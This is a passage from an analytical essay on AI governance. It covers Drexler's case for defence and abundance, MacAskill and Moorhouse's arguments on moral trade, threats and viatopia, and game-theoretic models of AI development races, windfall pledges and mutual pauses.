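If A takes 900 units and B takes 100, B is far richer than before but faces a rival with nine times its resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed resources in space first could come to dominate all the others without making any of them poorer, which would be a Pareto improvement if only resources counted.

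The payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* show that fear can lead states to seek domination even when greed gives them little reason to. Drexler marks the outcome when both states seek domination as "±100?", which averages zero if the odds are even. A state whose rival cooperates gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. A state whose rival seeks domination gets zero on average by doing the same, and −100 by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither did. Abundance has cut the reward for exploiting a peaceful rival to 5 points, but the penalty for being the only peaceful state is still 100. Drexler says that states with mutual confidence would cooperate, but gaining that confidence is difficult.

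A larger total could make war more likely. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds a trade barrier to the standard model in which a declining power may attack a rising one. Keeping the barrier leaves the two states with less to divide, which may reduce the declining power's incentive to start a war. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold increase in the total would give the declining power more to fight for, unless the losses from war grew as fast as the total.

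In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his work, Drexler accepts that a far larger total is not enough: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

### Whether defence could protect the weaker side

The 2024 essay asserts that "defensive stability" is possible between parties with unequal resources, but leaves out the reasons as beyond its scope. Drexler makes a fuller case in *Coercive Cooperation* and in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024). He starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that how much states have to fear from each other's weapons depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones.

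Drexler thinks AI could improve both. Automated industry could produce huge numbers of defensive systems, with built-in limits on how their owners can use them, and inspections could confirm that nobody is building the means to attack. He argues that it would not matter much whether a given technology favours the attacker, because people who ask that question assume that both sides deploy attack and defence on a similar scale. Under an agreement, defences could vastly outnumber the weapons they have to stop.

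The inspections would rely on what he calls structured transparency, which reveals specific facts while protecting other secrets. He suggests tools such as automatic redaction, time-limited access, and permissions that several parties must grant together.

The point about scale is a good one, but it depends on the agreement. Without one, a power with 900 units could devote nine times as much to fighting as a power with 100. The weaker side would be safe only if stopping each unit of attack took less than a ninth of a unit of defence. Even with an agreement, the commitment problem returns, because the weaker side has to trust that the stronger one is not secretly arming and will not abandon the limits later.

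Defences can be threatening. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI could enable a leak-proof missile defence, which would let its owner attack without fearing nuclear retaliation. This is presumably why Drexler wants states to coordinate their deployments.

Patell and Guest examine the "active shield", a type of weapon Drexler proposed in 1987, with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack. They identify several conditions that such shields would have to meet. Rivals would need to be able to confirm that the constraints are real and that the owner is not building unconstrained replacements. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the owner's arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons. Finally, the shields would have to be impossible to fool, because an owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy might hide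 a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest note that current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to this kind of deception.

Simpler constraints look more achievable. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace has to detect only its own location and doesn't have to determine who started the war. States already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised launch, although these locks restrain individuals and not the state itself. Patell and Guest also report Drexler's point that the guarantee need not be perfect. If a first strike would probably fail and a defence would probably succeed, a rival already has less to fear.

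Evidence about particular technologies is mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker. An engineered virus can spread before anyone develops a cure, and an attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one weakness that defenders missed. It also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, but it treats the wider question of how to favour defence as open.

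On computer security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes research by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending, and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws. But he thinks AI may also help defenders design systems with fewer flaws. More encouragingly for Drexler, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that in warfare generally, defence has historically had the advantage.

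Drexler could fairly answer that most of this evidence concerns much weaker technology than he has in mind. He calls it a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He writes in *Coercive Cooperation* that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. But "properly positioned" assumes a lot in this example, since someone would have to run a worldwide surveillance system with the power to intervene. Drexler acknowledges that this suggests dystopian possibilities.

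His claim is best read as a promising hypothesis, because none of these essays gives a worked, costed design for a defence that holds against a side with nine times the resources. Nuclear deterrence has a longer record of protecting weaker states from stronger ones, and if Fearon is right, it would survive advanced AI. But it protects only states that have nuclear weapons or allies who do, and Drexler considers it too fragile to rely on, since a single failure could be catastrophic.

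### Why the prospects have to be understood early

Drexler's argument works only before people become rich or a country wins the race. Someone who already has 500 units may find 900 as tempting as someone with 0.5 units finds 0.9 today. A country that has clearly won no longer faces the risk that made trying to seize a larger share unattractive.

Until then, uncertainty about who would win helps. Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no government can justifiably be confident of winning, because it does not know which research methods will succeed, what its rivals have built in secret, or what they have stolen. For example, the hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

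If the uncertainty ended, the side that saw itself losing might use force while it still could. Drexler considers the option of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could destroy electronics, including data centres, across hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A state might gamble that its rival would respond in kind and not escalate further.

In the same essay, Drexler predicts that the capabilities he relies on will arrive in this order: provably secure software, structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity and the ability to deploy new systems quickly. Overwhelming, verifiable defence would come last because it depends on all the others. This order is a problem for his argument because one side could win the race before the defences exist, and until they do, each state would have to hold back without their protection.

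In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes preparing for what he calls a late pivot. Governments would continue to compete for now, while analysts study defensive systems and experts from rival countries hold unofficial talks. When the danger becomes obvious enough to break the old consensus, leaders can turn to plans that already exist, and arms industries can switch to producing defences. The preparation should be politically easy because it requires no change in official policy today. Drexler already saw the need for it in 2018, when he said that serious policy discussion had no room for such possibilities and that reality would eventually give that discussion "a hard shove".

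The preparation seems worthwhile even if the pivot never comes, because draft agreements and inspection methods would be useful in other negotiations. But the plan lets the race and its pressure to neglect safety continue in the meantime, and it relies on governments trusting each other when they are likely to be most afraid. It also leaves a lot undecided. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about several questions, including how far economic power will become concentrated, how such a world could go badly wrong, and which technical or policy work would be most valuable.

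## MacAskill and Moorhouse on trade between people with different values

A division of the gains from AI can be peaceful, generous and acceptable to almost everyone and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. MacAskill (2025) makes this argument about the whole future of humanity in the essay series *Better Futures*. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. They think trade between people who want different things could recover much of the loss. Trade works very well when one side wants only a little and the other wants as much as possible, but less well when everyone wants as much as possible. Threats could also destroy more than trade creates.

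MacAskill gives an example with rough numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves on average 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent times 10 per cent). Making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent times 90 per cent), or 36 times as much.

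### How a good future could fall far short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any one time. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people today would presumably accept this future at once.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. A future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. By this measure, they think the common-sense utopia could be worth very little. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the value it could.

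A civilisation's size doesn't guarantee a good future either. A civilisation could settle every galaxy but mistreat its digital minds. It could also fill the galaxies with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster on some theories of well-being and ideal on others. The inhabitants might be content and never notice a mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may behave like a product of several factors, so that one low score makes the whole value low. A future that scores 0.9 out of 1 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth has an average score of 0.73, but a product of only 0.03. If five factors were each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, three quarters of futures would be worth less than 0.034.

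All this depends on how value adds up. Someone who thinks there is a fairly low limit to how much good humanity can do may regard the common-sense utopia as close to that limit already. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and the others "fussy", and they argue that most views with a limit turn out to be fussy too:

- If the limit applies to the value of the entire universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to it. Value is then linear in practice.
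- If the view scores good and bad things separately, even tiny amounts of bad matter. On one version, a future could lose half its possible value because one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources went to something bad.
- If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it really is easygoing. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would then be no better than extinction, while adding a single happy star system would make the same future nearly ideal.

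In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay on LessWrong, MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. Someone else could reasonably keep the intuition and give up linear values instead, and this is probably the weakest point of the argument. The case for trade, however, requires only that some people have linear values, because those people lose by their own standards whenever resources are held by someone who has little use for them.

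A review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative value, even though humanity could easily create a future worse than extinction, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. In that case, giving humanity more power could do harm. Replying to readers in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not consider such futures very unlikely. He also warned against thinking of a future worth 0.00001 as barren, since its joys would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

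### A trade over a hundred galaxies

Humanity could avoid these losses if nearly everyone came to hold the right values and acted on them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the second of their joint essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this unlikely, partly because people can accept a moral argument without acting on it. They put more hope in moral trade, meaning exchanges that at least one side makes to improve the world by its own standards. For example, one person might start recycling if another stops littering.

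Suppose Ada and Ben each hold 50 of 100 distant galaxies. Ada has linear values and wants to fill as many galaxies as she can with flourishing lives. Ben is satisfied with one galaxy, but he cares a great deal about nature on Earth and would like Ada to protect some land she owns there. So Ben gives Ada 49 galaxies, and Ada protects the land. Ada ends up with 99 galaxies instead of 50 in return for a small sacrifice, and Ben gives up only galaxies he didn't want to use.

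If the law forbids the trade, or if nobody arranges it, Ada misses about half of what she could have had and Ben goes without his favour. Neither can complain of unfairness, since they hold equal shares, so their division is acceptable but far from the Pareto frontier. The loss is larger if Ada starts with less. If she has 1 galaxy and Ben has 99, trade would still bring her to 99, so a ban would deprive her of almost everything she could have had.

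The example doesn't settle how much Ada gives Ben in return. She gains from any deal in which she gives up less than the equivalent of 49 galaxies, so Ben could ask for much more than one favour.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said that two sides like these might each get 99.99 per cent of what they would want if they controlled everything. Ada and Ben differ over place and quantity, but people could also trade because one is more patient or more willing to take risks than the other.

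The outlook is worse if Ben also has linear values and wants to fill galaxies with something else. The two can then gain only by finding a hybrid, a single use of the galaxies that both value highly. For example, they might create people who are very happy and very wise.

| What Ben wants | Ada without trade | Ada with trade | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy and a favour | 50 | 99 | Keeps his galaxy and gains the favour |
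| As much as possible; a hybrid is 90 per cent as good for both | 50 | 90 | Rises from 50 to 90 |
| As much as possible; a hybrid is 40 per cent as good for both | 50 | No trade | Stays at 50 |

If two sides hold equal resources, a hybrid helps only if each side considers it more than half as good as its favourite use, and even a perfect hybrid would only double the value each side gets. MacAskill guesses that good hybrids are rare, because the best use of resources by any one standard is probably far better than the next best.

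This matters because abundance may produce more people with linear values. Someone who has satisfied every ordinary desire could still want more copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Forethought points out that great wealth has not made billionaires especially generous. They give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

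Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a trade that could work even for these people, as long as they share some goal. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of themselves at 1, and a galaxy devoted to something they all care about slightly, such as flourishing civilisations, at 0.001. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations and gets 1. If they all choose the shared good, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000.

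This deal would not be worth making with fewer than a thousand owners, so many people must hold a share. It also tempts owners to cheat, because one who goes back to simulations gains 1 and loses only 0.001. Forethought thinks the shared good is most likely to be funded if power is widely spread but governments can still collect taxes. Voluntary contracts were surprisingly hard to design, partly because people with advanced technology might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid paying for it.

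### What has to be in place first

Ben can sell his galaxies only if his ownership is secure. If Ada could seize them, she would have no reason to pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that, perhaps within decades, the world may let whoever first reaches resources in space claim them. Nearly everything could then belong to the few who were most willing and able to grab it.

The contract also has to last, because otherwise Ada could protect the land until her ships had reached the galaxies and then build on it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, and to find and negotiate deals with very little effort. Both sides would still have to trust the systems that enforced the contract, and those systems don't yet exist when governments are deciding whether to race.

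Parties who could rely on later trade would have a strong reason not to fight. A party with linear values sees little difference between half of everything and an even chance of all of it. But if Ada expects to buy Ben's galaxies afterwards, a peaceful split is worth 99 to her and the gamble only 50. She would prefer to fight only if her chance of winning were above 99 per cent. This could matter a great deal for avoiding a race, because Drexler's argument from abundance does not work for parties with linear values. The prospect of trade gives Ada this reason for peace only if Ben wants something different from her and she believes in advance that the sale will go through.

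Trade also requires that power is not already concentrated among a few people. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that if AI concentrated power, decision-makers would probably hold fewer value systems between them. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the details matter little as long as well-intentioned people control the first superintelligence, since they could work out the answers later. In the interview, MacAskill responds to this kind of view by arguing that any single actor probably has the wrong values, even after reflection, and that people who gain total power tend to be worse than average.

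Even where many people hold power, a majority could ban the goods that a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the bans on most recreational drugs.

Finally, some of the traders have to aim at what is actually good. Otherwise everyone could get what they want without the future being much better. Forethought makes a rough guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic in this way, they will make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear values. If everyone started with equal shares and those with modest wants sold nearly everything, the altruists could go from a thousandth of all resources to about a hundredth, a tenfold gain but still a small share. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Before he considered arguments such as this one, he put it below 1 per cent.

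According to the critical review, it would be a very specific and perhaps unlikely situation if only some people held correct values and those people had significant power. This is a fair objection to using trade to reach the best possible future, but it does not apply to using trade to improve a deal, because Ada and Ben both gain by their own standards whether or not either is right about ethics.

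### How threats could destroy the gains

Suppose Ada is dealing with Cal instead of Ben. Cal wants as many galaxies as possible for monuments to himself, and he threatens to fill 5 of his 50 galaxies with suffering unless Ada gives him 40 of hers. Ada thinks suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, which is the top of the range in MacAskill's own estimate. If she gives in, she keeps 10 galaxies. If she refuses and Cal carries out the threat, the suffering in his 5 galaxies cancels the value of her 50. Either way she is far worse off than before the threat, and Cal has put only 5 galaxies at risk.

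Threats like this can benefit the person who makes them even if nobody carries them out, because they worsen the victim's no-agreement outcome, which under Nash's solution gives the threatener better terms. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people. On views that count good and bad separately, the whole future could be worse than extinction if a small number of threats were carried out.

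MacAskill calls extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade. Paying farmers to close factory farms, for example, would give other people a reason to open the cruellest farms they could and then demand money to stop. Enforcing a law against threats would require telling these people apart from farmers who really wanted to sell meat. Technology that lets people bind themselves to promises might make the problem worse, since it could also let them bind themselves to threats. Forethought doubts that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because spreading knowledge of it could make threats more likely.

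### Viatopia, a way-station before the final division

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think anyone knows enough today to design an ideal future. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes aiming instead for a stage from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, and later generations have often found their plans appalling. Others, following the philosopher Karl Popper, solve urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that when many huge problems arrive together, this second approach gives too little guidance on choices such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

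A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It would keep many futures possible and give people the means and motivation to reflect on their values. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. In the interview, MacAskill accepted a comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, where a few dozen people who disagreed about policy agreed on procedures.

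The interviewer asked whether the idea was vacuous. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought, but said it rules some things out, such as handing the world to an AI system programmed with one moral theory. It also leads him to favour spreading power widely, while some people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate it.

Trade would appeal to negotiators because rivals would not have to agree now on what all the galaxies are for. But waiting could make a deal harder to reach. Forethought notes that many people bargaining today would be content once they had enough for their ordinary wants, but by the time they are very rich they might have linear wants, valuing each extra unit of resources as much as the last. The parties would therefore probably have to settle early who holds what, with strong protection against seizure, and leave open only how people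 use their holdings.

A participant in the discussion thread questioned whether it makes sense to aim for a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think humanity will probably miss it, so it might be better to keep improving society and accept a very good result that falls short of the ideal. The two approaches would involve much the same steps at first, because low risk and good collective decisions would help with either. They would differ over a deal that brought large benefits soon but permanently ruled out better futures.

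### Unequal starting shares

Trade begins from whatever people already hold. Forethought acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how power is distributed among the bargainers and on what would happen without an agreement. If Ada holds 90 galaxies and Cal holds 10, and they both have linear values and share no goals, they will find no trade to make and will still hold 90 and 10. People without galaxies, animals and future generations have nothing to sell, so they gain only if one of the owners happens to care about them.

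An equal division at the outset would only partly help. With 20 billion galaxies in reach and 8.3 billion people, each person would receive about 2.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if people could not easily trade these shares, many galaxies would go to owners who had no use for them. If people could trade freely, someone struggling to buy food might sell all 2.4 for a modest pension. The sale would be voluntary and leave both sides better off, but the low price would reflect the seller's poverty. Within a few years, a small number of buyers could own most of these galaxies. A guaranteed income like the one Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe would let people refuse such offers, if it began before trading did.

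## A model of the race, and what sharing the prize does to it

Unequal starting shares are also a reason to race, and developers can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed this problem in a small mathematical model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by the winner to give away part of the prize.

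In the extended model, competitors who promise to give away the whole prize can all end up better off, because none of them then gains by cutting corners. But the promise achieves little if it covers only half of the prize or if the competitors only half believe it. This makes the result hard to apply if the prize is control over other people, which a winner may be unable or unwilling to give up.

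### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

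A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than capability. At μ = 0.5, a team gains twice as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

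Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader chooses safety level Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e, because choosing less would only add to its own danger.

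With a lead of 0.1, for example, the leader's AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe if enmity is 1, and a 20 per cent chance if enmity is 0.5. If enmity is 0.1, the leader can make its AI completely safe.

On average, the best of n teams leads the second-best by μ/(n + 1). If μ is no larger than e, the risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

If μ is larger than e, some leaders are so far ahead that they reach complete safety with room to spare, and the formula needs a correction:

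1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)<sup>n+1</sup> / (e(n + 1)μ<sup>n</sup>).

For two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 83 per cent. With five teams it rises to 92 per cent, because the best two are usually closer in capability. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

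### Giving away the prize

Bova and colleagues study another way to reduce enmity, in which each team promises to give a share τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. The promise takes effect only if all the teams join. This is a simplified version of the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI developers to give away extreme profits.

Teams may value a donated prize less than one they keep. The model represents this with a donation enmity, d, on the same scale as enmity towards a rival. If d = 0.4, a donated prize is worth 0.6 to every team, whoever donates it.

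A team that wins safely then gets (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d), or 1 − τd. A team that loses to a safe winner gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). The donation is worth the same to both, so the difference between winning and losing is only (1 − τ)e. Dividing this difference by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity:

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The teams choose their precautions as if this were their real enmity, so the earlier risk formulas still apply. The table shows the results for two teams with μ = 0.5, e = 1 and d = 0.4.

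| Share given away | Winner's payoff if safe | Loser's payoff if safe | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83% | 0.08 |
| 50 per cent | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 73% | 0.15 |
| 90 per cent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 28% | 0.42 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |

Pledging to give away the whole prize helps both teams because they can expect very little without the pledge. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner has only a one in six chance of avoiding disaster, so each team expects a twelfth of the prize's value. With the pledge, both are certain of a donated prize, which they value at 0.6 of one they keep. They would gain from the pledge even if they cared much less about good causes, as long as a donated prize was worth more than a twelfth of a kept one to them.

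Sharing the first half of the prize lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points, while sharing the last tenth lowers it by 28. A leader chooses complete safety only when its lead is at least as large as the effective enmity. The average lead in this example is about 0.17, so enmity has to fall a long way before most leaders choose complete safety.

In the less dangerous race that Bova and colleagues use as their main example (μ = 2, e = 0.5), teams would accept a full pledge only if a donated prize was worth at least about 0.6 to them. Teams generally have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. That finding is encouraging, but the paper warns policymakers against making a race more dangerous on purpose to get a deal.

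In the worked case, a team would keep to the pledge even after learning that it was ahead. Without the pledge, it would avoid disaster only half the time even with the largest possible lead, 0.5, and 0.6 for certain is better. But if enmity were 0.5, a leader with a lead of more than 0.3, as would happen in 16 per cent of races, would do better without a full pledge. Such a leader might still accept a smaller one, since Bova and colleagues show that teams that know their positions can often reach complete safety without giving everything away.

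Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar but weaker effect in a model of three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of becoming the commercial leader, and π is the prize, the share of the industry's value that goes to that leader. In Gan's illustration the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month, and the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. The labs race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

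Halving the prize's share lowers the risk to 49 per cent. If speed made no difference to who won the prize, the risk would be 12 per cent. Some risk would remain because each lab would still prefer to finish earlier and would take into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A common limit on all three labs would lower the risk to 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts. The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the prize explains less of the danger if the starting risk is lower.

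### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
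| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team can tell when a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a team that knows everyone's capability takes risks when a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. When capability matters a lot, two teams are more likely to be close than both weak, so it is then more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

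This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces that assumption with a "decisiveness" parameter, which determines how much a lead improves a team's odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time.

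In one of their simulations, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, open information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close together cut corners. When luck plays a larger part, teams gain less by cutting corners, and the reduced competition between distant teams matters more. Emery and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive if AI advances mainly by adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which methods will work.

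In these models, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can then hold each other back, because each expects that if it breaks away, the other will race.

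Secrecy weakens this threat. If firms hide new models until release, one firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices, so restraint can break down when detection takes too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who monitor AI research inside companies could shorten the delay.

The two kinds of model are compatible. Openness can provoke a last-minute contest between close rivals if it shows who is ahead, but it helps them keep an agreement if it shows who is speeding up. The second effect seems more relevant to a deal between companies or governments, which would have to last for years. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to promote secrecy, which would make openness harder.

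### Whether racing serves the racers

In the race model, each team does what is best for itself given what the others do, and together they usually cause a disaster. Several recent papers argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish team.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

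They then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because hurried development increases many dangers at once. Making AI do what its developers intend would not by itself avert a preventive war, for example, or stop someone from using AI to seize power. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could steal the winner's leading model, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to defend themselves.

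A country now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. So on these numbers, racing never leaves a country worse off than holding back, whatever the rival does. The case for holding back depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back too.

Suppose a country that holds back has an 80 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. It expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. If racing lowers the chance of the rival's restraint to p, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is less than 2.4 only if p is below 70 per cent. So holding back is the better choice only if it raises the chance of the rival's restraint by more than 10 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, and take no position on what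 to do if a rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and wrote in 2025 that no real race had begun.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time. They measure the harm from a disaster, C, relative to the value of a safe victory, so C = 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

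For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

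The second threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone prevents few disasters. It still wins 18 per cent of the time while its rival races, which lowers the risk of disaster only from 15 to about 12 per cent. Gan finds something similar for companies. If one of three labs slows to the speed best for all of them, it achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

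Sharing the prize lowers both thresholds. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If it were worth more than about 0.61, two equal states could keep a mutual pause even if a disaster were no worse for them than losing a winner-takes-all race. A generous division could therefore make a pause easier to keep and also compensate whoever comes second.

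Unequal states have more trouble agreeing to pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, it prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once C exceeds about 1.4. The state that is behind joins the pause only when C exceeds about 3.6, because racing gives it a much better chance of catching up. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

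Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a pause, but argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes, none of which directly measures how leaders weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Dung is also a co-author, so the two papers are not fully independent.

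*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its winner-takes-all model, a disaster harms all the players equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second, and it deters no one, however large it is.

The disagreement is over whether one country's restraint changes the probability of a disaster. If a disaster is equally likely whoever wins, its severity doesn't affect whether a country should hold back. If a careful winner is less likely to cause a disaster than a careless one, restraint can be worthwhile when the disaster would be bad enough. The second assumption seems more realistic, at least if extra time for safety research reduces the danger.

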